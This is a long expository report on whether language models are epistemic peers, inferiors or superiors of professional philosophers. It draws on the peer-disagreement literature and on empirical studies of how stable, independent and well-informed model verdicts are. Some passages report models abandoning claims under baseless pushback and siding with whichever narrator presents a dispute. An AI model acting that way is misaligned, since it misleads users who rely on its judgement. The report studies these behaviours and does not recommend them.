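# Whether a language model is an epistemic peer, inferior or superior of professional philosophers

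## What is an epistemic peer, an inferior and a superior?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, call someone your epistemic peer on a question if they are as well placed as you to answer it correctly, your epistemic superior if they are better placed, and your epistemic inferior if they are worse placed. The distinction matters a great deal to one of the field's younger debates, about what you should believe when you find that someone else has considered the same question and reached a different answer. Epistemologists developed these terms for disagreements between people. But language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also produce answers to philosophical questions, with supporting arguments, so one can ask whether a model is the peer, inferior or superior of professional philosophers.

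The best-known example in the debate is a restaurant bill. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who can all see the total and agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. One of them does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each owes $43. Another does the same and becomes highly confident that each owes $45. These two have divided many bills this way and nearly always agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is especially tired tonight, neither has had more wine than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks it quite clear that the first diner should lose confidence in $43 and gain confidence in $45. He also thinks, though he grants that this is less obvious, that the diner should end up with roughly equal credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in the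 two figures.

The diners are peers because of their track records, the past answers from which one can estimate each person's reliability. Reliability here means the share of questions of a given kind that someone answers correctly. If the friend had been right in nine out of ten past disagreements, she would be the first diner's superior at splitting bills, and he would have good reason to accept her answer of $45. She would be his inferior if she had been right in only one out of ten, and her answer would then give him little reason to doubt his own.

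People can be worse placed to judge a question for different reasons, and Christensen gives everyday examples of two. A friend who thinks Christensen may well have had cereal for breakfast has less evidence than Christensen, who vividly remembers having bacon and eggs. Another friend is sure that her child is the best violinist in the school. She and Christensen have both heard the child play many times, but she assesses that evidence badly because she is the child's parent.

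Anyone can check the diners' bill by arithmetic, so it is a poor model of a philosophical dispute. Christensen therefore adds two weather forecasters who study the same data and know the same models, but must also judge how similar weather patterns are. One puts the chance of rain at 55%, the other at 45%. Their records are equally good by the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none). If it rains, the 55% forecast scores 0.45² = 0.2025 and the 45% forecast scores 0.55² = 0.3025; if it stays dry, the scores swap. A lower average is better, and averaging over many days reduces the effect of luck. Christensen says that here too each should move towards the other's forecast. The forecasters are closer to philosophers than the diners are, since they weigh considerations that don't settle the answer, but they can check their forecasts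 against the next day's weather.

### Two definitions

The term "epistemic peer" goes back to Gary Gutting, who used it in 1982 for people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, kept the virtues and added evidence. On his definition two people are epistemic peers with respect to a question if and only if:

1. they are equals in their familiarity with the evidence and arguments that bear on that question, and
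2. they are equals in "general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness, and freedom from bias".

The requirement about evidence is the evidence condition, and the requirement about virtues is the competence condition. How exact the equality must be depends on the context. Kelly compares this equality to sameness of height. Many people are the same height by ordinary standards, but a precise enough measurement might find a difference between any two of them.

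Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines a peer only by how likely each person is to be mistaken. You count a friend as a peer on a claim you are both about to judge if and only if you think that, if you end up disagreeing, you are equally likely to be mistaken. When one of you says yes and the other no, exactly one is right, so you count her as a peer if you give her a 0.5 chance of being right, as a superior if you give her more, and as an inferior if you give her less. Elga concedes that his usage is nonstandard. He defends it by arguing that it would be odd to call a friend your equal on a claim if you expect that she would more likely be the one in error in a disagreement over it, however clever, well informed and unbiased you think she is.

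Kelly's definition also differs from Elga's in describing how two people actually compare, rather than how one rates the other. Misleading evidence can make it reasonable to think a wise adviser is a fool, and Elga holds that you should then rely on your rating, even though it is mistaken. Whether a language model is a philosopher's equal is a question of fact, but how she should respond to its answer depends on what she has reason to think of the model.

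The definitions can also give opposite results for the same pair. Suppose Ruth and Omar are appraisers who date paintings before a laboratory tests the pigments. Ruth knows every document in the archive. Omar has read half of them but is the better judge of what a document proves. They have disagreed forty times about whether a painting was older than its label, and the tests have shown each of them to be right twenty times. They should count each other as peers under Elga's test, barring some special circumstance. But they fail both of Kelly's conditions, since Ruth has more evidence and Omar has better judgement. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, describes how strengths can offset each other within competence too. Scott is better at logic and Tim is better at reading instruments, but they may still be equally reliable overall.

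A person can also grant that someone else meets all of Kelly's conditions without counting them as a peer in Elga's sense. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. Ann may grant that Beth is as thoughtful, informed and quick-witted as she is. But they have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be mistaken about it. Many philosophical disputes look more like this case than like the restaurant case.

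The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes likelihood peers, who are about equally likely to judge a claim correctly, from conditional peers, who are equally likely to be right supposing they end up disagreeing. Janice and Danny, two mathematics students, are peers in both senses. When their homework answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. But a person can regard someone as a likelihood peer and not as a conditional peer. For example, someone who is very confident that the globe is warming may think Taylor is about as likely as he is to judge this correctly, since she knows the same facts about expert opinion. But if he learned that Taylor denies it, he would think there was a 95% chance that he is right and she is wrong.

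Two people can be about equally reliable overall even when one of them is far more likely to be right where they disagree. Suppose they answer a large set of yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 98% of them, both are wrong on 1%, and they disagree on the remaining 1%. If the first person is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements, the first person's overall reliability is 98.95% and the second's is 98.05%. Most people would call those scores equal, but the first person is nineteen times as likely as the second to be right when they disagree. If the scores were exactly equal, the odds would be even, because the questions that both get right add the same amount to each score.

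### Peers on what?

Whether someone is your epistemic peer, inferior or superior depends on the subject and the circumstances. Kelly notes that objectivity and thoughtfulness vary from one subject to another, and Elga notes that you might count someone as a peer about arithmetic but as less than a peer about euthanasia. In one of King's examples, a golfer's caddy has an IQ ten points below the golfer's but reads short putts better, so the caddy is the superior on whether a particular short putt will break to the left. Even if you and a friend have equally good track records overall, that is no reason to treat her as a peer in a heatwave if you know that she can't think clearly in the heat and you can.

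Ranking philosophers is complicated because philosophy includes formal logic, ethics, the interpretation of Kant and much else. The same thinker can be a superior in logic and an inferior in ethics. Whether someone is the peer of professional philosophers in general therefore depends on an average over questions that may have little in common.

The evidence condition is also harder to apply to philosophy than to restaurant bills. Two philosophers may know the same thought experiment and have the same gut reaction to it, but if one takes the reaction as evidence about morality and the other takes it as a fact about human psychology, it is unclear whether they share their evidence. Lo Guercio (2013), in *A Reply to Palmira*, argues for dropping the condition, because someone who knows the same data and disagrees only about their evidential role should still count as a peer. Palmira (2013),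 in *On the necessity of the evidential equality condition for epistemic peerage*, defends the condition.

*Philosophical Peer Disagreement* (Lo Guercio, 2012), the article that began this exchange, included the idea of an epistemic perspective in its definition of a philosophical peer. Lo Guercio used it to distinguish strong peers from weak peers, and strong disagreements from weak ones. He holds that philosophers should move towards each other's views in a weak disagreement, but that a strong disagreement gives them no reason to revise. Presumably the strong cases are those in which the perspectives themselves differ. His view has some appeal, because if two people differ over what counts as evidence, their different conclusions are no sign that either has made a mistake, as one of the diners must have. It is less clear whether this justifies them in keeping their views. A perspective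 can be mistaken too, and a person who learns that equally able people hold a different one gains some evidence about how likely hers is to be mistaken.

### How rare peers are

King thinks that epistemologists have focused on a situation that hardly ever arises, which he calls acknowledged peer disagreement. It requires that two people really disagree and don't just use a word in different senses. They must also have the same evidence on the question, be equally disposed to respond to it well, and have good reason to think that all of this is true.

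He tests the evidence condition on the narrowest view of evidence, which counts only arguments, because arguments are the easiest kind of evidence to share. Mike and Keith, his "Typical Philosophers", are veteran metaphysicians with similar training who have argued for years about whether properties such as redness exist as abstract universals. They don't meet the condition, because the arguments they know overlap a great deal but not completely. Peter and David, his "Scrupulous Philosophers", read the same books and articles on free will, go to the same conferences and keep matching logs of the hours they spend thinking about it. They might meet it, but probably few philosophers behave like that. If intuitions also count as evidence, even Peter and David fail, since one has the intuition that freedom requires indeterminism and the other has the contrary intuition. Each can report his intuition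 to the other, but the other doesn't come to have it as a result.

Equal competence is also hard to find, and harder still to confirm. It may depend on background beliefs, logical skill, carefulness and freedom from bias. The most straightforward check would be a track record, but King says this is often unavailable.

King defends his strict standard against the natural objection that peers need only be roughly equal. He imagines two detectives, Holmes and Mason, who share all their evidence in a murder case except one piece, which only Holmes has and which proves the defendant guilty. They are peers on the looser standard, but Holmes has no reason to revise his view when Mason disagrees. More people qualify as peers under a looser standard, but their disagreement may matter less.

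This objection works well against Kelly's definition. It works less well against Elga's, because if Holmes knows about the extra clue, he will already expect Mason to be the mistaken one and won't count him as a peer. But Elga also concludes that peers are scarce, for a different reason. He argues that on tangled moral and political questions, the people you count as peers will mostly be people who already share your views on related questions. In *Peer Idealization and Internal Examples in the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Kenyon (2020) makes the related complaint that the literature grew up around a highly idealised peer, and that the habit of using disputes between named philosophers as examples entrenched this ideal. Kenyon adds that this habit drew attention away from the ordinary ways in which colleagues go wrong.

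Disagreement can be a problem even if epistemic peers are rare, and King doesn't claim otherwise. In many disputes it is unclear who is better placed to judge, and someone with no reason to think she is better placed seems to have a problem whether or not the other person is her exact equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to body weight. Hardly any two people weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell which of two people is heavier, you will choose between them much as you would if their weights were equal. Comparing a model with a philosopher could easily leave us unable to tell which is better placed, and that would not justify ignoring the other side.

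### What a peer's disagreement calls for

Conciliationism is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement should move you towards the peer's opinion. On its best-known version, the equal weight view, the peer's opinion counts for as much as your own. Suppose you give a claim a credence of 0.8 and your peer gives it 0.2. With equal weight the result is (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5, and both of you should suspend judgement. You average your confidence in a claim, not the answers themselves, so nobody in the restaurant should conclude that each share is $44. Elga, who defends the equal weight view, warns that it is not a general instruction to average, since the weight depends on how likely you thought the other person was to be right. His main argument uses horse races. You and an equally skilled friend judge a long series of close finishes and never learn the official results. If you could be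 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that you had been right in about seventy and were the better judge. It is absurd that you could reach this conclusion merely by comparing her answers with yours. Conciliationists usually add Christensen's Independence principle, the rule that you must judge an opponent's reliability without relying on your reasoning about the disputed question. Critics have since written conciliationism's obituary and declared that there is no hope for it, according to *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025), which defends the view.

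The steadfast view is that you may sometimes keep your opinion unchanged when a peer disagrees. Kelly defends it for people who have thoroughly scrutinised the evidence and arguments. He argues that you can learn something about what the evidence supports from a peer's belief, but that the belief isn't further evidence about the matter itself. Adding it to evidence you have already weighed would count the same thing twice. What you should do depends on who read the evidence correctly. If it supports a credence of 0.8, the person at 0.8 may stay there and the person at 0.2 should move. But both think they read it correctly, and the view gives neither a way to find out. Peter van Inwagen defends steadfastness on the ground that a philosopher may have an insight she cannot put into words. Richard Feldman replies that her opponent may have one too. Kelly agrees that you should give considerable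 weight to the judgement of someone with better evidence or greater competence. Whether someone is your peer, inferior or superior therefore matters to both camps, and they disagree only about how to respond to peers.

### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model reaches an answer differently from the diners, detectives and philosophers in these examples, who are all people. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, largely from websites, books and articles. At each step an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters so that this token would have received a higher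 probability. After trillions of tokens the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a journal article defending free will or one arguing against it. In the next stage, called post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations, on ratings of its answers by people or other models, and on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Post-training shapes how the model answers, how much working it writes out first, and which opinions it will state. When someone then asks the model a question, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the software picks one token after another, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. In this report, a model's verdict is the answer it gives to a philosophical question, whether or not the model believes anything.

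## Does a language model have a philosophical opinion that counts as a separate voice?

Suppose a philosopher asks a chatbot whether free will is compatible with determinism, and it answers yes. She could doubt that she has learned anything, for two reasons. The model might have answered no if she had worded the question differently, in which case it has no stable opinion to rank against a philosopher's. Or it might answer yes only because that is the majority view in its training texts, in which case its answer only repeats them.

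### How stable the verdicts are

Recent models mostly give the same verdict when someone rewords a question. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two verdicts on each of 100 moral scenarios. Ten pairs of scenarios differed only in wording, and every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of these pairs, whether it answered at once or wrote out some reasoning first. With only ten pairs, these rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger test, which used 262 reworded prompts and four models. One prompt asks whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Rewording produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first.

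Madur also found that letting a model reason first changed its verdict on 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the ethical theory it named as the basis for that verdict on 9% to 19%.

Larger changes in presentation change models' verdicts more often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had four models, all older than most of Madur's, judge who was to blame. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, about as often as verdicts changed when the models were given the same post again. Retelling the same events from another point of view, for example in the third person, flipped 24.3%.

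The format of the question mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to another part of the prompt, or gave no instructions, and only 35.7% of the verdicts matched across three formats. Some of this disagreement is probably measurement error, because another model had to sort free-form advice into categories of blame, and two people who tried the same sorting agreed on only 66.1% of a sample. But even the formats that asked for a fixed category agreed only 67.6% of the time. The changes in verdict were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model's verdicts on philosophical questions.

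An unstable source can still be ranked, because we can partly work out how much the instability lowers its reliability. If retelling a story doesn't change which verdict is right, then at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. A flip rate of 24.3% therefore means that at least 12% of the verdicts across both versions are wrong.

A stable verdict can still be wrong, though. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that changed its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous moral choices when the two options swapped places. Further training on moral argument, in which the model supplied its own reward, cut this to 6.6%. But when given each side's account of a dispute in turn, the trained model sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, barely down from 45.3% before training. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt worked better than the training, reducing the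 two rates to 2.1% and 26.8%.

A model's moral judgments can also change with the character it is assigned. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models play each of 100 characters while answering a standard moral psychology questionnaire, which asks for 30 ratings from 0 to 5. Each model answered every item ten times per character. Ratings varied across characters with a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the model. They varied far less when a model repeated an item as the same character, by about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for Grok 4, at a setting that allows little randomness.

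A model that answers as a character on request hasn't changed its mind, any more than an actor has. It is harder to decide which character's answers count as the model's own. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares survey answers under several framings using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.4's agreement with its original answers averaged 0.80 when only the wording of the instruction changed, but was 0.55 when it was told to answer as a language model. Those questions were political, but answers to a philosophical survey could easily vary in the same way. It is probably most sensible to rank the model as people ordinarily use it, without an assigned character.

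Philosophers also defend their views, and a model that gives in to any objection would be a poor opponent. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with remarks such as "That's baseless" and classified 32,340 replies. The models kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The models had been asked for facts, explanations and advice in fields such as health, law and religion, so the rates may not carry over to philosophy.

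It is also unclear what rate one should hope for. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test in which a user objects for five rounds without ever offering a good reason. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that ignores only empty pressure from one that would also ignore a sound argument. In *Do language models have consistent moral views*, an informal experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Mistral model never changed its answers, while a Llama model reversed its view of a case about an archer after hearing an argument from dignity. If that argument was good, the Llama model did better philosophy despite being less stable.

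### What training does to a verdict

Post-training strongly influences which verdicts a model will state and how firmly. In the experiment with characters, differences between developers accounted for 96% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) in how consistently models repeated their ratings, while model size accounted for almost none. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines this consistency. That is plausible, but models from one developer may also share architecture and early training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. Tracking one model through its training is a more direct test. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* discusses an early study that tracked models' opinions during training on human feedback. On the blog's interpretation, larger models mostly just learned faster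 from this training.

Developers also publish rules on contested questions. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude both call for balance where reasonable people disagree, and the constitution adds that Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political and social topics. A model that follows such rules may survey the arguments without giving a verdict. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), the models often disclaimed personal preferences before answering moral dilemmas, and Mistral sometimes refused to choose. People who want a verdict can ask for a hypothetical one. In *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal experiment using a questionnaire on which professional philosophers had stated their own positions, the experimenter asked five models how they would answer "if you had opinions".

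We can't rank a model against philosophers on questions it declines to answer, because a refusal is neither right nor wrong. We can rank it on questions where post-training has fixed its answer, but the firmness of that answer is poor evidence of good reasoning. If a company trained its model to reject moral relativism, the model might do so however the question was worded and however hard users pushed back, but it would be exactly as reliable on that point as the people who chose the answer.

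### Ranking a source that may believe nothing

Some writers think a model's output isn't a judgement at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk through likely continuations. The same procedure produces true and false sentences, and nothing in it distinguishes them. On their view, a model's conclusion is only the point where the walk stopped. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, calls AI "statistical aggregation software" and argues that beauty, value and obligation presuppose feelings and perceptions that such software lacks.

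Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that disagreement between two runs of a model on one prompt, or between two different models, is pseudo-disagreement, which gives nobody a reason to change their beliefs about the world. He starts from Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that if two ideally rational people begin with the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge between them what probability each now gives to a claim, those probabilities must be equal. Disagreement between such people would therefore be a sign that one of them has evidence the other lacks. But two runs of a model on one prompt have the same information and differ only through random sampling, while two different models differ because their developers built them differently.

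A natural reply is that a thermometer has no beliefs either, yet people still rank thermometers by how often they are right. Elga's definition of a peer fits this reply because it mentions only the chance of being mistaken. Kelly's definition is harder to apply because it requires thoughtfulness and similar virtues. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, similarly argues that AI systems can function like human experts, so people must decide which of these "pseudoexperts" to rely on, just as they must with human experts.

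The reply also weakens Konigsberg's conclusion. If two thermometers from different factories read 20 and 25 degrees in the same room, someone who had trusted the first should now trust it less, even though neither has private evidence and they disagree only because of how the factories made them. All that matters is whether the readings tend to follow the temperature. Konigsberg's conclusion is more plausible for repeated runs of one model, which are more like reading the same slightly jittery thermometer twice.

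It may well be true that nobody can judge beauty or obligation well without feeling. If so, models should be less reliable than people on those questions, but someone would have to check that prediction. The comparison with thermometers fails here, because anyone can test a thermometer in melting ice and philosophy has no obvious equivalent.

Philosophers of science also dispute whether AI is more like an instrument or an expert. Boisseau (2026) argues against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also contend that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. This seems right for language models. A user can ask a model for its argument and assess that argument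 herself, as she could with an expert but not with a thermometer. She may still use the model's error rate to decide how far to rely on its verdict, as she would with an instrument.

### When agreement adds nothing

Even a reliable verdict may be worthless to someone who has already heard it from the same source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes the point with followers. Suppose a guru's disciple believes whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, the disciple's agreement tells you nothing, because the disciple would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Goldman calls such a follower non-discriminating, and the condition is exact:

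P(follower agrees | leader is right) = P(follower agrees | leader is wrong)

A source is independent if the errors of the sources already counted don't explain its errors. How much a source adds depends on where it falls between independence and copying. For example, if you start at even odds on a yes-or-no question and a source that is right 60% of the time says yes, your probability for yes becomes 0.60, or odds of 3 to 2. If a second source, also right 60% of the time, says yes too, you multiply those odds by the chance that it would agree if the first source were right, divided by the chance that it would agree if the first were wrong.

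| Second source | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Copies half the time | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Always copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The source in the middle row copies the first source on half the questions and answers the rest independently. It agrees with the first source 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of the time when the first is correct, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the time when it is mistaken. When the two agree, the odds that they are correct are 3 × 0.8 to 2 × 0.7, or 2.4 to 1.4, which is a probability of 0.63. Copying half the time removes about two thirds of the increase in probability that an independent source would have provided.

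Several philosophers think Goldman's principle treats dependent believers too harshly. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who take a belief from someone else usually still use their own judgement. They choose whom to trust, and they would stop trusting a source that began to talk nonsense. A disciple like that is less likely to agree with the guru when the guru is wrong than when the guru is right, so her agreement is some evidence for the guru's view.

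In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes that how much agreement counts as evidence depends on whether you should have expected it before hearing the thinkers. If you could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief counts only as much as one person's. This must be correct when the prediction is certain, because the twenty would then have agreed even if they were wrong. When the prediction is less than certain, predictability alone can mislead. Two independent sources that are each right 99% of the time will agree on about 98% of yes-or-no questions, but the second one's agreement still raises the probability that their answer is right from 0.99 to 0.9999. We should therefore ask how likely the two would have been to agree if the first had been wrong.

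### Many runs and many models

Asking one model the same question ten times is close to the bottom row of the table. All ten answers come from the same parameters, so a false belief that training put there will show up in every run. Ten answers of yes therefore don't justify the probability of 0.98 that they would if they were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right. Repetition is still useful for finding out what the model usually says. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled each model 15 times on 200 of the quarrels and found that GPT-4.1 hardly ever varied, while DeepSeek V3 often spread its answers over several verdicts. One answer is enough to learn GPT-4.1's view, but it could misrepresent DeepSeek V3's.

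Different models share many mistakes on questions with known answers, though they are less obviously copies of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers, but it is an exploratory comparison on only 46 questions.

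*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate. On its multiple-choice test, models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right only 80% of the time, would have scored over 99% by majority vote.

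Philosophy has no answer key, so we can count how often models agree but not how often they make the same mistake. David Freeborn gave a variety of models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a questionnaire for professional philosophers. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that the models often agree with each other even where philosophers are divided. Similar texts and similar post-training could explain this agreement, but so could the models all being good at philosophy. Madur's five models were unanimous on 79 of the 100 scenarios, and their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance. Some of that low agreement is built in, because he defined the 21 as those on which at least one model dissented. The dissent still shows that the models aren't pure copies of one another.

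If five models all reject a philosophical thesis, their agreement is stronger evidence than one model's verdict but probably much weaker than five independent verdicts. If each model is right 60% of the time and you start at even odds, unanimity raises the probability that the thesis is false to 0.88 when the models are independent, but only to 0.60 when they are copies of one another. Nobody has measured where real models fall between those figures on philosophical questions.

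Some of what models write goes beyond their sources. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) presents philosophical conversations with chatbots, and many of the more striking phrases in them did not turn up in a Google search at the time. This is evidence that the models were not repeating text word for word, but it is weaker evidence that their opinions are original, because a model can defend a borrowed opinion in new words.

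### How a summary can beat its sources

Suppose the worst about independence, and imagine a model that does nothing but report the majority opinion in its training texts. It could still be more reliable than any of the people who wrote them. Take three judges who decide a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

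0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, a machine that reports the majority answer is right 64.8% of the time. This is a simple case of Condorcet's jury theorem. The advantage grows with the number of voters, and with 101 of them the majority is right about 98% of the time. So even if a model merely aggregates opinions, as Leiter Reports claims, it doesn't follow that the model is anyone's inferior.

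A summary can therefore be reliable without being independent of the votes it summarizes. Someone who has heard none of the three judges learns a good deal from it, but someone who has already counted the votes learns nothing. A judge who knows only her own opinion is in between. If the summary contradicts her, both of her colleagues must have voted the other way, and the chance that they are right is 0.60. The summary is her superior in Elga's sense, even though it adds nothing to the three votes.

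By the same arithmetic, a majority can be less reliable than a single judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. A summary improves on its sources only if they are right more than half the time on the question at hand.

It also needs the sources to be reasonably independent. If two of the judges always copy the third, the majority is right 60% of the time and the summary has no advantage over a single judge. Philosophers learn from the same teachers and read the same journals, so they certainly depend on one another to some extent. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* uses jury theorems to study how much this dependence could undermine a philosophical majority, and criticizes both sides of the debate for not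 having quantified the effect.

Real models don't accurately reflect how many philosophers hold each view either. A philosopher who publishes twenty papers on a thesis contributes more training text than one who rejects it in a footnote, and post-training can move the model's answer away from the view that text favoured. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, found that models also overstate how far philosophers agree. Even a model meant to report the majority view might therefore report the wrong one.

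## Does a model trained on the published arguments share the philosophers' evidence?

A model with opinions of its own could still be in a worse position than philosophers because it lacks some of their evidence. Kelly's evidence condition requires peers to be equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question. If published arguments were the only evidence in philosophy, a model trained on a large part of the literature would come close to meeting this condition. But philosophers also rely on intuitions (how a case strikes them when they consider it), their own life experience, unpublished conversations, and what they know of their colleagues' opinions.

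### What a model retains of the literature

Training a model on a text doesn't guarantee that the model can use it, because the model keeps no copy of it. The model can usually state an article's main argument if many other texts discuss the article, but it may be able to say very little about an article that appears once and isn't discussed elsewhere. Even a model that states an argument correctly when asked for it by name may not bring it up when answering a relevant question. Philosophers have the same problem, since they forget most of what they read. Kelly's condition is about familiarity, so a list of the texts in a model's training data wouldn't settle whether the model meets it.

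Many chatbots can also search for documents while answering and add the text they find to the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall it. This helps only if the search finds the right texts. Himmelreich and Meyer, in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026), complain that general-purpose research agents invent citations and fail to distinguish good philosophical research from other material. They add that ChatGPT sometimes cites obscure Reddit posts. The editor who published their piece had just tried another AI tool, designed to synthesise scientific literature, which seemed to have access to hardly any philosophy.

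Himmelreich and Meyer built their own tool, PhilLit, which runs on Claude and searches only academic sources, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and PhilPapers, a large index of philosophical writing. It then checks every title, author, year and page range against bibliographic databases and deletes any detail it can't confirm. The user gets an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words and an annotated bibliography. These checks can confirm that a cited article exists, but not that the overview describes its argument correctly. Himmelreich and Meyer say they don't yet know how good the overviews are, and were planning two studies in which philosophers would assess overviews of topics they already know well.

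All of this comes from users' experience in early 2026 and doesn't include a measured rate of invented references. Newer models may do better. It is also hard to find out how much paywalled philosophy a model was trained on, because the developers of the leading models don't publish full lists of their training texts. A model can still learn about a paywalled article from an open draft, a review, an encyclopedia entry or a reply. It may then pick up the article's main argument but miss a qualification in a footnote. But most philosophers know the literature outside their own specialism in much the same way.

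How much an invented reference matters depends on what the model uses it for. An objection to utilitarianism is no worse if the model credits it to a paper that doesn't exist, because a reader can still assess each step of the argument. But if the model cites three such papers to show that most experts reject utilitarianism, it has given no evidence for that claim.

The model is very probably ahead in breadth, since its training covers far more philosophy than anyone could read in a lifetime. A specialist is more likely to be ahead on recent or little-discussed work in her own field. So the two will rarely have exactly the same arguments available, and the difference doesn't always favour the philosopher.

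Models have much less access to unpublished discussion than philosophers do. Philosophers learn from seminars, conferences and referees' reports which arguments their colleagues have tried and given up. When a referee finds a fatal flaw in a paper, its author may abandon it, and then neither the argument nor the flaw appears in print. A model that later produces the same argument would have to find the flaw for itself. Some of this discussion is online, in blogs, podcasts and comment threads. The loss is probably small on much-discussed questions, because someone usually publishes a good objection eventually. It could be larger on a question that only a dozen people are working on.

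### Evidence that depends on feeling

Even complete recall of the literature might leave out something essential. Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), writing on Leiter Reports, objects that models lack feelings. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Beauty, value, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings, sentiments and perceptions.
2. Language models are software for aggregating statistics, and they have no feelings, sentiments or perceptions.
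3. Something that can't feel, see, hear or care about a subject can't help a philosopher to understand it.
4. So language models can't help philosophers to understand beauty, value, obligation or virtue.

Kaufman states the first two steps and puts the rest as a rhetorical question, so the third step is a reconstruction. It is also the weakest step, because a deaf physicist can help a musician understand why two notes clash, and a historian who has never been near a battle can help a soldier understand a war. It is more plausible to claim only that whoever lacks the relevant feelings lacks some of the evidence. That would be enough for a model to fail the evidence condition on these subjects, even if it could still be useful.

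The first step could also mean either that nothing would be beautiful or obligatory if people had no feelings, or that anyone who judges beauty or obligation must have those feelings. Kaufman needs the second, stronger claim, and the first doesn't establish it. For example, nothing would be funny if nobody ever laughed, but someone with no sense of humour could still learn which jokes are funny by watching audiences.

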